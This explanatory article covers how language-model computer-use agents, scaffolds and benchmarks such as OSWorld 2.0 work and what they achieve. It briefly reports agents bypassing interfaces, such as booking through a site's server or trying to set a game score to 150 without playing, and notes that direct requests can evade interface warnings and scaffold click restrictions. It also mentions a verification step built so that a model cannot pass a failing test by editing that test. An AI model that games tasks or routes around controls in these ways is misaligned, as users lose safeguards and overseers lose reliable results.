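# Can Language Models Automate General Computer Work and Keep a Working Memory? What Agent Systems Achieve

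## The claim, its parts, and how a language-model agent works

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes what text is likely to come next. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing and then on examples of useful work, so that it can answer questions, draft letters and write code. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model outputs an action, such as a mouse click or a typed command, other software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which outputs the next action. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released an early agent of this kind to developers in October 2024 under the name "computer use". OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed in January 2025 with Operator. By the autumn of 2026 both companies were selling agents that work in the same browsers and desktop programs that their customers use.

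OpenAI made the boldest public claim for such an agent on 3 September 2026, the day it released its model GPT-6 Astra. "Anything you can do on a computer, Astra can do for you. Fast," the company wrote in a post that NDTV Profit reproduced. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, closed the launch briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). OpenAI's Charter, as quoted by Business Standard, defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

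OpenAI's longer descriptions are more modest. The launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, lists jobs such as filling out online forms, updating customer records and installing and testing software, with the qualification that Astra waits for the user's input on consequential decisions. On a product page of the same name, OpenAI offers to help teams "automate more of the work they already do". An agent that takes over only the calendar and the expense forms would satisfy "more", but "anything" is false if there is one ordinary job the agent cannot do.

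### Solved, or far from solved

Three days after the launch, Leon Furze (2026), a consultant who writes about AI in education, judged in *Computer Using AI is Solved* that developers had mostly solved computer use. Furze was writing about Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and did not think that either amounted to AGI. The evidence comes largely from Furze's own work, where a Claude browser extension manages parts of Furze's website, updates course materials and does business administration. An earlier Claude was much less capable in the test that Furze (2024) described in *Claude Computer Use*. It needed about 2 minutes and 40 seconds to open a mock course site, find an assignment and write an answer that Furze called terrible.

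Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (July 2026) reached the opposite verdict two months earlier. It covers GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and a few other models, all older than Astra. Its verdict rests on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. The best-known benchmark for computer use is OSWorld. According to Epoch AI's *OSWorld*, the first version has 361 tasks from forums and tutorials, such as duplicating the last two slides of a presentation. The agent gets the instruction and a virtual machine, a simulated computer on which it can do no harm. A small program, which Epoch AI calls an evaluation function, then scores the attempt.

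Steelman Labs used the second version, OSWorld 2.0, which has much longer tasks. The best model in July fully completed only about a fifth of them. The company also criticizes how agents do the work. When asked to book a hotel suite, GPT-5.5 read the site's source code, found the address where the server accepts reservations, and sent one there directly instead of filling in the booking form. Steelman Labs argues that agents take such detours because they are poor at seeing and clicking, that the detours are expensive and can have side effects, and that some work can only be done through the screen.

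Steelman Labs is a startup building a rival kind of agent, so it stands to gain if current agents fail, but it did not measure the low score itself. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, quotes the benchmark's makers, who also found agents "far from reliable computer use". Clark expected scores to rise quickly, as they had on the first OSWorld. The dates explain only part of the disagreement, because even after Astra's release the trade outlet PYMNTS reported, in *OpenAI Hands Banks a Shortcut Around Billion-Dollar Core Rewrites*, that the best AI finishes fewer than a third of long, realistic jobs. Furze and Steelman Labs also apply different tests. Furze asks whether an agent can take over a person's everyday chores, while Steelman Labs asks whether it can complete long jobs and handle any interface that a person can. An agent can pass the first test and fail the second, since someone who only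 wants a hotel room booked will not care how the agent does it, unless its workaround breaks something.

### Five premises

OpenAI's sentence is short, but a good deal has to be true before an agent can stand in for a person at a desk. Writing software is one of the things people do on a computer. Any job longer than a few minutes requires remembering what has happened so far. And "do for you" suggests that the user can go and do something else. Spelled out, the claim has five premises:

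1. Breadth: the tasks are all the tasks that a person does at a computer.
2. Unity: one model does them.
3. Software: the same model also writes programs.
4. Memory: it keeps the information it needs, both during a job and from one job to the next.
5. Independence: it does all this without a person checking the work or finishing it.

The claim needs all five parts, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another. For example, a firm could cover every task in its offices with forty specialised agents, which would show breadth but not unity, because no single model would be doing all the work. Steelman Labs' own design divides work in a similar way on a smaller scale, since it separates planning from execution and gives motor control to a separate component. If it succeeded at everything, the launch line would be true only of the system as a whole.

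Skill at programming can make up for a lack of skill elsewhere, which makes it easy to misread. In the hotel example, GPT-5.5 completed a clicking task by writing code. That works only where a program can be controlled without the screen, usually through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. Without such access, a model that programs well but clicks badly can't do the task, so a test of one ability does not measure the other. OpenAI says on its page for business customers, also titled *GPT‑6 Astra*, that Astra can both write code and work through everyday applications that have no API.

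An agent's memory can fail even when each of its skills works. An agent may handle twenty customer requests correctly and then, on the twenty-first, ask for a delivery address that the customer gave it last week. Memory loss is harder to notice within a single long job. OpenAI acknowledges that when software condenses the earlier part of a job into a summary, the summary can leave out why an attempted fix failed. The agent may then try the same fix again, even though its programming skill has not declined.

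A completed task does not show whether the agent worked independently. Meta has an agent, Muse, that phones businesses to book appointments and get quotes. *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous* (Shivam) reports that Meta ran an internal test in which human contractors made some of the calls Muse could not complete. One employee had told colleagues that an insurance company kept hanging up on Muse. A phone call is not quite a computer task, but hidden human help could make any agent's record look better than it is.

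An agent system may also involve a person by design. OpenAI sells Astra to businesses with confirmation policies, which can require approval before consequential actions, and with automated review of potentially unsafe tool calls. Astra is not fully independent when a customer turns these controls on. That doesn't prove it would go wrong without them, since many firms want a second signature on payments even from their most trusted staff. When Astra launched, Axios considered it an open question whether it could do advanced real-world work without critical errors, and the answer determines how much of this checking a customer can drop.

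### One small job, step by step

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), is the fullest public account of such a loop. Codex is OpenAI's agent for writing software.

Before a model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, and replaces each token with a number. Images are also converted into tokens. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once. According to Bolin, this limit covers the model's output as well as its input. A tool call is a model's written request for one action. The model can't perform the action itself, so other software, called the scaffold (many engineers say "harness"), reads the request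 and carries it out.

Suppose a user has a folder with three invoices and asks an agent to rename the files so that each name starts with the invoice date. The agent's only tool runs typed commands.

1. The scaffold puts together the first input: the developer's general instructions, a description of the tool, the location of the folder and the user's request. The model reads this and writes a tool call for `ls`, the command that lists the files in a folder.
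2. The scaffold runs `ls` and adds the output to the end of the input: a.pdf, b.pdf, c.pdf. The model reads everything from the top, now with three file names at the bottom, and writes a call for a command that extracts the text of all three.
3. The scaffold adds the text of the invoices. Two of them spell out the month. The third, from a supplier named Harrow, has the date 04/05/2026, which could mean 4 May or April 5. Further down, the same invoice gives 18/05/2026 as the deadline for payment, and since there is no eighteenth month, the day must come first. The model writes three renaming commands, one of which turns c.pdf into 2026-05-04-harrow.pdf.
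4. The commands succeed, and a successful renaming command prints nothing, so the scaffold adds an empty result. The model writes another call for `ls`, to see whether the names have changed.
5. The scaffold adds the new list. The model finds three dated names in it and writes a message to the user, with a remark that it took the Harrow date as 4 May. The message contains no tool call, so the scaffold stops the loop and the user has control again.

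An agent that works through the screen runs the same loop, but it reads screenshots instead of text and issues clicks instead of commands.

The loop stops when the model stops requesting tools, and nothing in it tests whether the dates are right. If the model had overlooked the payment deadline and chosen April 5, the fifth step would have looked much the same, including the confident message. The check in the fourth step happened only because the model requested it, and it could have caught a failed command but not a misread date.

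The model also reread the whole history at every step. Bolin explains that Codex sends the complete conversation with each request because the server treats each request independently. If the opening input has *p* tokens and each step adds *d*, the model reads *p* + (*k* − 1)*d* tokens on its *k*-th call and *np* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens over *n* calls. If *p* is 5,000 and *d* is 1,000, the five-call invoice job takes 35,000 input tokens in total, and its longest input is 9,000. A 200-call job takes 20.9 million, and its longest input is 204,000. Servers avoid much of the repeated computation by reusing earlier results for the unchanged part of the input, but the input stays the same length. As He (2026) describes in *Context engineering*, tool results, the model's own reasoning and the user's messages accumulate until the input reaches the token limit or contains material that adds expense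 without helping.

### Where an agent can keep what it knows

Unlike a person who had renamed those invoices, the model has learned nothing about Harrow. A model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, determine how it responds to a given input. No step of the loop changes them, so the model is the same at the end of the job as it was at the start. In the later steps, it could use the fact that Harrow writes the day first only because the invoice's text was still in the input.

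So anything an agent "remembers" has to be either in the model's current input or in storage that a tool or the scaffold can read. Suppose another Harrow invoice arrives next month, dated 06/07/2026, with no payment deadline to show whether that means 7 June or 6 July. The agent can interpret the date correctly, other than by luck, only if it has access to the answer. Last month's invoice would provide it if the agent opened that file, and so would a note. Anthropic describes agents that write notes to a file outside the context window and read them later, but this works only if someone has set it up and the model has written down the right thing.

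Changing only a model's input can have a very large effect on its performance. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small game-like worlds that come without instructions, so the agent must work out the rules by trying things. Business Standard reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when the test software discarded the model's reasoning after every move, and 99.9% in a setup that retained it. The weights were the same both times. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, which runs the test, adds that the second setup also condensed long conversations, so the gain may not be due to the retained reasoning alone. Both changes were to the scaffold, so a score for Astra is hard to interpret without knowing which scaffold produced it.

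## How a model is connected to a computer

The agent that renamed the invoices had one tool, which ran typed commands. Other agents have a mouse, a written description of the open window, or a list of requests that some program accepts. Suppose the user now wants the date of the Harrow invoice entered in an accounting program. Here is what a model would read and write on each of the four usual routes:

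| Route | What the model receives | What the model outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshots, mouse and keyboard | A picture of the screen | "Click at 405, 157", then "type 2026-05-04" |
| Accessibility tree | A text list of the window's controls, with entries such as "text field, Invoice date, empty" | "Set field 12 to 2026-05-04" |
| Command line and code | Text that earlier commands printed, such as the contents of a file | A short program that changes the date in the file where the accounting program keeps its records |
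| API | A description of the requests that the program accepts, and its replies to them | "Update invoice 318: date 2026-05-04" |

The routes differ in how much the model can find out, what the job costs, and how it goes wrong.

### Screenshots and clicks

In the screenshot approach, as OpenAI's developer guide explains, the model outputs a list of actions, such as a left click at a given point followed by a word to type. The scaffold performs them, takes a new screenshot and sends it to the model. The program on the screen doesn't need built-in support for agents, so the agent can at least attempt anything that a person can see and click. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark that spans several operating systems, uses screenshots as its main setting because all of them can supply screenshots.

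To click "Save", the model has to give the button's screen coordinates, a step engineers call grounding. Part of the difficulty is converting coordinates between image sizes. If the scaffold shrinks a screenshot from 2880 by 1800 pixels to 1440 by 900 before sending it to the model, it has to convert a click at (405, 157) to (810, 314) on the real screen. Without this conversion, almost every click will miss. An earlier version of OpenAI's guide *Computer use* recommends full-resolution screenshots because they make clicks more accurate, though they also use more tokens. The rest of the difficulty is locating the control in the screenshot, and models have improved at this quickly. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can point to a given control in screenshots of professional software, OpenAI reports 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra, against 76.9% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

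A click on the right pixel can still fail. Liu, Zhong and Shi (2026) point out in *Tactile* that a screenshot may show the word "Send" but usually doesn't show whether the word belongs to a button that currently works, or what should change after the agent presses it.

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) divided the agents' runs into five-step windows and sorted these by activity. Visual grounding was the most common activity, at 15.5% of the windows, while carrying out the plan accounted for 10.1%. Nearly 14% of all actions were waiting.

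One remedy is to take fewer screenshots. OpenAI's first tool for computer use accepted one action per call. The current one accepts a batch, so the model can click a field, type a date and press Enter before it gets another screenshot. Results on OSWorld 2.0, a test of 108 long tasks with about 27 checkpoints each, give some idea of the effect. With batching, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 103 steps per task instead of 190. The share of tasks in which it met every checkpoint rose from 18.5% to 20.6%, and the average share of checkpoints it met per task rose from 49.3% to 54.8%. The cost per task fell only slightly, from about $76 to $72, because the model made far more tool calls in total when it could batch them. If a warning box opens after the first click in a batch, the remaining actions go to the wrong place, so OpenAI advises developers to return a screenshot after each short group of actions.

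Screen agents fail more often because they get the procedure wrong than because they cannot find the right control. In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 440 tasks in 18 desktop programs, letting some use only the screen and others only prepared commands. They then read 80 failed runs by their best screen agent, which used GPT-5.4. In 39% of these runs, the agent could not find the right menu or control. In the other 61%, it got the procedure wrong, for example by doing things in the wrong order or stopping before a necessary confirmation.

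### The accessibility tree

Operating systems let programs describe their windows in text so that screen readers can read them aloud to blind users. The description is a tree in which a window contains panels, and panels contain buttons and fields. Each element can have a role, a name, a value, a state (such as "disabled") and a list of supported actions. An agent that reads the tree can trigger a button's "press" action without using screen coordinates.

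Tactile, the system that Liu and colleagues built for Mac computers, tries the tree first. If the tree doesn't help, it looks for text on the screen, and it uses plain vision last. With Tactile, OpenAI's Codex completed 50.0% of a set of desktop tasks within 100 steps, up from 41.1%. The gain was ten percentage points for programs with good trees and under six for the others. Liu and colleagues also report gains for three other agents, but those figures use the best result from several settings for each task, which overstates Tactile's benefit.

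The quality of an accessibility tree depends on the program's developers. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) counted missing labels in recorded screens from Android apps. In the newer of its two collections, from 2024, about 43% of the elements that needed a description had none. For input controls, such as text fields and checkboxes, the figure was about 73%, or 69% if the grey hint text inside a field counted as a name. An agent filling in such a form may read "text field, empty" four times and be unable to tell the invoice date from the payment date. Some of the unlabelled images were probably decorative, so the 43% figure somewhat overstates the problem, and desktop programs may differ. But people who demonstrated tasks in these apps tended to touch the better-labelled elements, so a benchmark built from their demonstrations may make trees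 look more useful than they are.

Trees can also be out of date, and a drawing canvas or a remote desktop may appear in them as one blank element. They can also be very large, since a practical desktop program can have thousands of elements. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) reports that a tree can add thousands of tokens to every step. On sampled tasks, agents that also received the tree needed more steps in some programs, including Chrome. *MCP-Driven Accessibility Tree Standardization for AI-Powered Screen Reader Agents* (2026) describes a web agent whose scaffold cuts the tree off at a fixed number of tokens, which hides the rest. The same paper counts the time needed to extract a tree as a drawback, so using text is not automatically faster than using a picture.

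### Code and APIs

A typed command takes few tokens, and a short program can correct three hundred invoices as easily as one. Code can also access information that a screenshot leaves out. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a spreadsheet cell that shows 1,240. The cell may contain that number or a formula that adds up the cells above it, and the two look the same. In general, if two different states of a program (its files, settings and stored data) produce the same picture on the screen, no model can tell them apart from the picture. In the spreadsheet, clicking on the cell would show the formula, but this takes an extra step each time, and the user has to suspect that there is a formula.

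An agent that works through code fails when it can't find where a program keeps its data, or when the task concerns how something looks. When Yang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 only a command line on OSWorld 2.0, its partial score was 45.9%, compared with 54.8% with screenshots.

An API is faster still in principle, since the agent doesn't have to find a button or work out a file format. But someone must have built the API, and the agent can do only what it supports. The prepared commands in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues had the same limitation, because the agents could use the shell to look around but had to make every change through the commands. The best command agent, with GPT-5.5, passed 48.2% of the tasks, while the best screen agent, with the older GPT-5.4, passed 59.1%. The gap was mostly due to the commands, which could satisfy only 37.6% of the test's checkpoints.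 After the researchers added the missing commands, the command agent passed 69.3%. They knew what the test would check when they added them, so 69.3% is an upper bound rather than a forecast of what an ordinary user would get.

Zhou and colleagues read 80 command-line failures and found that 94% came from commands that were missing or did not behave as documented. They also describe a subtler error. When a person creates an object in a graphical program, it gets a default name, but an agent that works through commands often has to supply the name itself and may guess wrong.

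The routes are easy to combine. For Astra, OpenAI now recommends a single tool that runs programs the model has written. These programs can read files, move the mouse and take screenshots.

### What a scaffold does

An agent's developers decide which of these routes the model gets and what happens between its turns. In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) examined the source code of 13 open-source coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, and found that they have less in common than their shared purpose suggests.

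Seven of them mainly use the plain loop from the invoice example. In Aider, the user chooses the files and the model has no tools. The model writes its edits as text, and the scaffold applies them, runs the tests and sends back any errors. Agentless doesn't use that loop either. A fixed series of scripts narrows a bug down to a few lines, asks the model for 20 separate fixes and chooses one by majority vote. Moatless Tools explores a branching tree of possible actions, using the same search method as the Go program AlphaGo. It scores each branch between −100 and +100 and goes back to the promising ones.

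The number of tools ranges from none in Aider to 37 in Moatless Tools, but this count is a poor guide to what an agent can do. The minimal agent mini-swe-agent has only the command line, through which it can read, search, edit and run code like the others. Which tools a scaffold withholds is often more informative. In Prometheus, the step that verifies a repair can run commands but can't edit files, so the model can't make a failing test pass by changing the test at that point. Codex CLI, by contrast, rebuilds the list of tools before every request and lets the model ask for wider permissions in the middle of a job.

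Scaffolds also differ in how they check the work. Codex CLI has a second model that rates the risk of each tool call from 0 to 100, and the scaffold blocks calls rated above 80. One mode of Agentless responds to every edit with a message that the file was successfully edited, whatever the model wrote. The scaffold applies the edits only later, and the model never sees the real result.

Planning can be as simple as a checklist that the scaffold keeps outside the conversation and shows to the model at every turn. Some scaffolds also offer skills, which are instructions or commands prepared for a certain kind of job. OpenCode has a tool that lets the model load skills when it needs them.

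A subagent is a separate run of a model that does part of a job for another agent and has its own context window. It sends back a short report, so the main agent's input doesn't include, for example, the forty screenshots the subagent took while dealing with a difficult dialog box. This can greatly reduce the total input, which grows roughly with the square of the number of steps in a run. The 200-call job that took 20.9 million input tokens in a single run would take 5.9 million as four runs of 50 calls. The drawback is that a subagent has only the information that the main agent passes on or that it can find for itself.

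Subagents make the words "one model" ambiguous. If every subagent runs on the same weights, a single model does all the reasoning, though in separate runs without access to one another's input. If one subagent uses a different model, as the risk checker in Codex CLI does, "one model" is literally false. A stricter reading also requires that the result be due to the model and not to the software around it. Two systems from the summer of 2026 are test cases for these readings.

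### StateAct

The main agent in Salesforce's StateAct works through a command line, Python, a file editor and a checklist, and never uses the mouse. It starts a subagent for anything that requires the screen, and another subagent handles web pages through their underlying structure.

When the main agent reports that the job is finished, a separate run of the model, which Yang and colleagues call the finish gate, checks the result. It gets the user's instruction and access to the machine but none of the main agent's writing, so that writing can't influence its judgment. In one run, it found that only 8 of 14 calendar events were in the calendar's own storage and sent the agent back to work. The finish gate can send the agent back up to three times.

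Yang and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the system to see which ones mattered. Claude Opus 4.8 is the main model in every row below, and the scores are for OSWorld 2.0.

| Configuration | Strict completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own screenshot scaffold | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Command line only | 15.7% | 45.9% |
| StateAct | 26.9% | 61.6% |
| StateAct without the finish gate | 23.1% | 57.5% |
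| StateAct without checklist and compaction | 21.3% | 58.7% |
| StateAct with the mouse given to the main agent, no screen subagent | 18.5% | 51.3% |
| StateAct with a 31-billion-parameter model as screen subagent | 18.5% | 43.2% |

The gain over the benchmark's scaffold is small, about seven tasks out of 108, but the cost per task fell from about $72 to $7.80. The agent used the screen subagent in only 28 tasks, but the command-line row shows that it needed the subagent.

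Of the three removals, giving the mouse to the main agent reduced performance the most. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence for working on program state. But the change also removed the subagent's separate context window, so some of the loss may come from screenshots accumulating in the main agent's input.

The finish gate approved 68 of the 76 imperfect results that reached it. It detects missing files and unsaved changes, but it tends to misread a source in the same way the agent did. For example, a second run that overlooked the payment deadline on the Harrow invoice would also have approved April 5. A scaffold can also remove abilities. StateAct never gives the agent a turn in which to ask the user something, so it fully completed none of the six tasks that depend on asking. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each completed one of them in the ordinary scaffold.

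The last row of the table needs explaining. Salesforce's own model SFR-CUA, which has 31 billion weights, had a partial score of 7.6 on OSWorld 2.0 alone. The partial score was 43.2 when Claude Opus 4.8 was the main agent and SFR-CUA only operated the screen when asked. The announcement of *StateAct* on Hugging Face reports this as a rise from 7.6 to 43.2 for SFR-CUA and describes the model as "a small model, punching far above its weight". The pair had a lower partial score than Opus with only a command line, although it finished slightly more tasks.

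The jump is therefore weak evidence about small models. The more useful result is that on four easier tests, it hardly mattered which model operated the screen. On OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the first OSWorld, the partial score was 81.1% with the small model and 81.9% with Opus. A cheap specialist model is good enough if the main agent seldom needs it, which is an argument for using two models.

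### LongHorizon-Harness

*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Alibaba that divides the work among a manager, an executor and an auditor, normally all runs of the same model. The manager keeps a record of what the task requires and what has been done, but has no access to the computer. In each cycle, it writes out one subtask for the executor, which starts with an empty history, gets either the screen or the command line, and has up to 30 minutes. The auditor then inspects the computer without changing anything, and the manager marks an item as completed only if the auditor has confirmed it. The cycle can repeat up to 25 times. The auditor can therefore catch a mistake before the next subtask builds on it, whereas StateAct checks at the end.

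In one task, a dialog box in the network tool Wireshark stopped responding. An agent without the harness detected this but kept returning to the box for more than 400 steps. With the harness, the failure went into the record, and later executors collected the missing evidence instead. The score rose from 0.59 to 0.92.

The cleanest comparison is on WeaveBench, whose 114 tasks require both the screen and the command line. Alibaba's Qwen 3.7-Plus passed 51.8% of them in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming scaffold, and 80.7% when Ma and colleagues added their three roles to the scaffold. The same addition raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, from 69.7% to 77.2%.

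Their result on OSWorld 2.0 is harder to interpret. In the benchmark's published run, Qwen had screenshots and took one action at a time. It strictly completed three tasks (2.8%) and had a partial score of 21.5%. With the harness, which also gave it a command line, it completed nine tasks (8.3%) and its partial score was 35.2%. Some of the gain must be due to the command line. The same problem affects a smaller trial with Claude Opus 4.7. Ma and colleagues report that its strict completion rose from 20.0% to 34.3% in their summary, but from 20.6% to 35.3% in their results. Both versions come to about seven tasks before and twelve after.

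Auditing used between a fifth and two fifths of all tokens. The whole system used 3.6 times as many output tokens as the plain Qwen agent on OSWorld 2.0, but 24% fewer tokens on Terminal-Bench.

### Does success belong to the model or the system?

Ma and colleagues argue that capability depends on both the model and the harness. Their best evidence comes from 17 game-related tasks in WeaveBench, on which Qwen in the harness averaged 0.733 and Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model, averaged 0.680 in plain Claude Code. The experiment by Zhou and colleagues also supports this. GPT-5.4 passed 59.1% of the tasks through the screen and 24.3% through the original commands.

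The model still affects performance. Opus in the harness averaged 0.809 on those 17 tasks, so the stronger model was ahead again when the scaffolds were equal. Ma and colleagues accept that an audit can reveal a wrong answer but can't give a model an ability it lacks. Rombaut declined to compare the success rates of the 13 coding agents, partly because they ran on different models. Rombaut considered this a larger source of distortion than the design of the scaffold.

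Some evidence supports the common objection to the systems argument that better models will not need scaffolds. On the 17 game tasks, the harness tripled Qwen's token use but cut Opus's by a third, presumably because Opus needed fewer repairs. On the short tasks of OSWorld-Verified, where Opus 4.8 already completed 77.3%, StateAct added one point. New models have also caught up with elaborate scaffolds quickly. In September, two months after StateAct's 61.6%, OpenAI reported partial scores of 72.6% for Astra and 70.2% for Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0. These scores are not exactly comparable with StateAct's, because they come from a later version of the test and cover only the tasks that work offline. The example scaffold for Astra in OpenAI's guide is a short script with one tool and a limit of 20 turns.

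On hard tasks, however, the stronger models gained more from a scaffold. StateAct added 6.3 points to the strict completion of Opus 4.8 and 2.8 to that of the weaker Sonnet 4.6. Ma and colleagues' harness added about 15 points for Opus 4.7 and under 6 for Qwen, though on different selections of tasks. This makes sense, since good organisation is of little use to a model that fails at the individual steps. As models improve, they seem to stop needing a scaffold for tasks they can nearly do alone, but still benefit from one on tasks at the limit of their ability. Neither team tested a model of Astra's generation, so it is unknown how much either system would help Astra.

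The premise that one model does everything can stand if it means that a single set of weights fills every role, as in the best StateAct result and the main LongHorizon-Harness results. No agent meets the stricter requirement that the model work without a scaffold, since a model alone can't press a key. A fairer test is whether the scaffold is general. StateAct applies the same finish gate to all 108 tasks, and nobody had to rewrite it for the calendar or the spreadsheet. By contrast, people had to extend the repaired commands of Zhou and colleagues program by program, so an agent that depends on such work can use a program only after somebody has prepared for it.

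### When it matters that an agent avoids the interface

Steelman Labs objects that agents bypassed most of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks instead of solving them as intended. The hotel booking was one case. In another, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus bought a train ticket by sending the order straight to the website's server. In a third, Opus 4.7 tried to set a game's score to 150 without playing it. The counts in *OSWorld 2.0* fit this description better for GPT-5.5, which spent 78% of its budget on code, APIs and files, than for Opus 4.7, which spent about 37% on these and about 37% on the screen.

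Bypassing the screen matters to the user only if it does harm or costs more. Steelman Labs expects clicking to be cheaper, but for the agents of mid-2026 the evidence is against this. StateAct became nine times cheaper by avoiding the screen, and GPT-5.4 took 254 seconds per task with prepared commands and 456 with the mouse, though it failed more often with the commands. Steelman Labs, which has a product of its own that would benefit, may yet be right about future agents that click quickly and accurately. It points to WebGames, a set of simple browser tasks on which people succeed more than 95% of the time and models lag far behind.

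The objection is stronger when the user cares about the interface itself. A developer who asks an agent to test a booking form learns nothing about the form if the agent writes directly to the server. Sometimes the user also specifies the procedure. In one WeaveBench task, Qwen edited a document's underlying code so that the headings looked right, but it scored zero because the instructions required the word processor's own style commands.

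Interfaces also contain safeguards. A booking page may warn that a fare is non-refundable, and an agent that sends its request straight to the server can miss the warning. Direct requests can also bypass controls on the agent. In one of OpenAI's sample programs, the scaffold permits a click only inside one particular button. Such a rule offers no protection if the agent also has an unrestricted tool for sending requests by code.

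Some software can be operated only through the screen, such as an old stock-keeping program behind a remote desktop. OpenAI advertises Astra for internal tools without APIs, so customers will expect it to handle such software. A score earned largely through code is poor evidence that an agent can do this, and ScreenSpot-Pro tests only how accurately a model locates targets on the screen. A firm with such software should ask for results from agents that used only the screen. Zhou and colleagues measured one such result, 59.1%, but the model they tested is now several versions old.

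## Completing desktop tasks, from two-minute jobs to long workflows

Checking whether an agent has renamed three invoices is easy, but an expense claim is harder to judge because it may have the right total, a wrong account code and a missing receipt. A benchmark needs a rule that software can apply to hundreds of such results, and the same agent can look nearly perfect under one rule and unreliable under another. The two versions of OSWorld differ in both their scoring rules and their tasks. The best agents now score higher than people did on the first version, while the model that Anthropic released in September 2026 finished about two fifths of the tasks on the second.

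### The first OSWorld

The research group XLANG Lab created OSWorld and released it in April 2024 with 369 tasks. Many testers use only 361, leaving out eight that need a Google Drive account. An attempt either passes or fails. In the group's original study, people completed about 72% of the tasks. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Can Control Your Computer* (Jackson, 2024) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.9% in October 2024, nearly double the score of the next best system. Claude had trouble with scrolling and dragging, and in one demonstration it stopped its coding task to look at photos of Yellowstone National Park.

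Flaws in the benchmark caused some of the failures. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) reports that about ten people spent roughly two months working through some 300 reported problems. Websites had changed or had started to block automated visitors, some instructions were ambiguous, and some scoring programs rejected correct work. One task asked for double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, which had an empty line between them. Double-spacing the empty line and leaving it alone are both reasonable, so the checker had to accept both. Another task asked for a change to a code editor's background. The benchmark's makers had marked it as impossible, but an extension could do it. The team mostly repaired the checkers and left the tasks as they were, so that scores would stay roughly comparable. When the team launched the repaired version, OSWorld-Verified, in July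 2025, the best system completed 60.8% of the tasks.

Agents passed the human figure before the end of that year. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, which copies the official results, lists a system that scored 72.6% in December 2025, although it made ten attempts at each task and chose one. In March 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 72.1% with a single attempt. By August, Claude Fable 5 had completed 86.0% of the tasks using only the screen, and an agent from the company Intelligence Indeed that could also run code had completed 90.2%. The trade magazine R&D World (2026) lists similar figures from the companies' own measurements, with 85.0% for Fable 5, 83.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 78.7% for GPT-5.5.

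The comparison with people is loose. The 72% comes from the original tasks, so bad instructions or faulty checkers may also have caused some of the human failures. Most official results for agents come from a single run. Scores also depend heavily on how many steps an agent may take. Yutori lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 42.9% with a limit of 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. So a score of 86% is good evidence that agents can do this kind of task, but weaker evidence that they do it better than people.

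The tasks are also easy in ways that most office work isn't. *OSWorld 2.0* puts the median time a person needs at about two minutes, and an agent needs about 30 steps. The average task involves 1.35 programs or online services. Some tasks don't need the screen at all. One is to join two CSV files (tables stored as plain text), which a single typed command can do. In tasks like these, the agent has little to remember, and nobody changes the request halfway through. An agent that completes six of every seven tasks is still useful to someone with many small chores, but its score doesn't show how well it would handle an afternoon's work.

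### OSWorld 2.0

XLANG Lab and its collaborators built the second version, released in June 2026, to find out. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as in the first version, and about 70% of the 108 tasks take more than an hour. The average task involves 2.44 programs or services. Research, education and creative production make up over 40% of the tasks, and the rest include engineering, finance and administrative paperwork.

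Trained annotators, rather than people in the relevant professions, wrote about 90% of the tasks. They learned the software from tutorials and documentation, and took ideas from online discussions and their own work. The team also interviewed professionals and sent out questionnaires, but this produced few usable tasks. The workflows therefore reflect how informed outsiders picture professional work, and an accountant or a video editor might find some of them odd.

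The agent works on a computer that belongs to a fictional user, with emails, bank records and files whose names, dates and amounts agree with one another. The team built its own versions of 31 websites, including a mail service, a bank and a team chat, because live sites change and block agents. Controlling the sites also lets the team change the situation during a run, and in ten tasks new emails or chat messages arrive while the agent is working. In six tasks, which may overlap with those ten, the agent needs information that only the user has. A language model plays the user and answers the agent's questions from a fixed set of facts.

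At the end of the task, software compares the computer's final state with about 27 checkpoints, so the agent can do the steps in any order. Ordinary programs make most of the checks, but a language model answers yes-or-no questions such as whether an email suits the occasion. Its answers account for about 11.5% of the total score.

Two people completed each task before the team accepted it, so a capable user can do them. The team also ran strong agents to look for loopholes. For instance, if a task asks for the shortest walking route but the checker tests only the stops, an agent could get credit for a driving route.

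### An expense claim

One of the tasks is to submit a travel expense claim through ExpenseFlow, a company portal with an old-fashioned interface. A careful employee would do it like this:

1. The company's guide to expense claims is already open. The employee reads the sections on account codes and required attachments before filling in the form.
2. The receipts and electronic tickets are in the user's mailbox. They contain several figures, and the employee has to find the right amount for the claim.
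3. The employee compares the receipts with the travel charges in the user's bank account, to make sure that each one matches a real payment.
4. During this work, a new email arrives that changes the claim. The employee has to notice it, change the plan and go back over what is already in the form.
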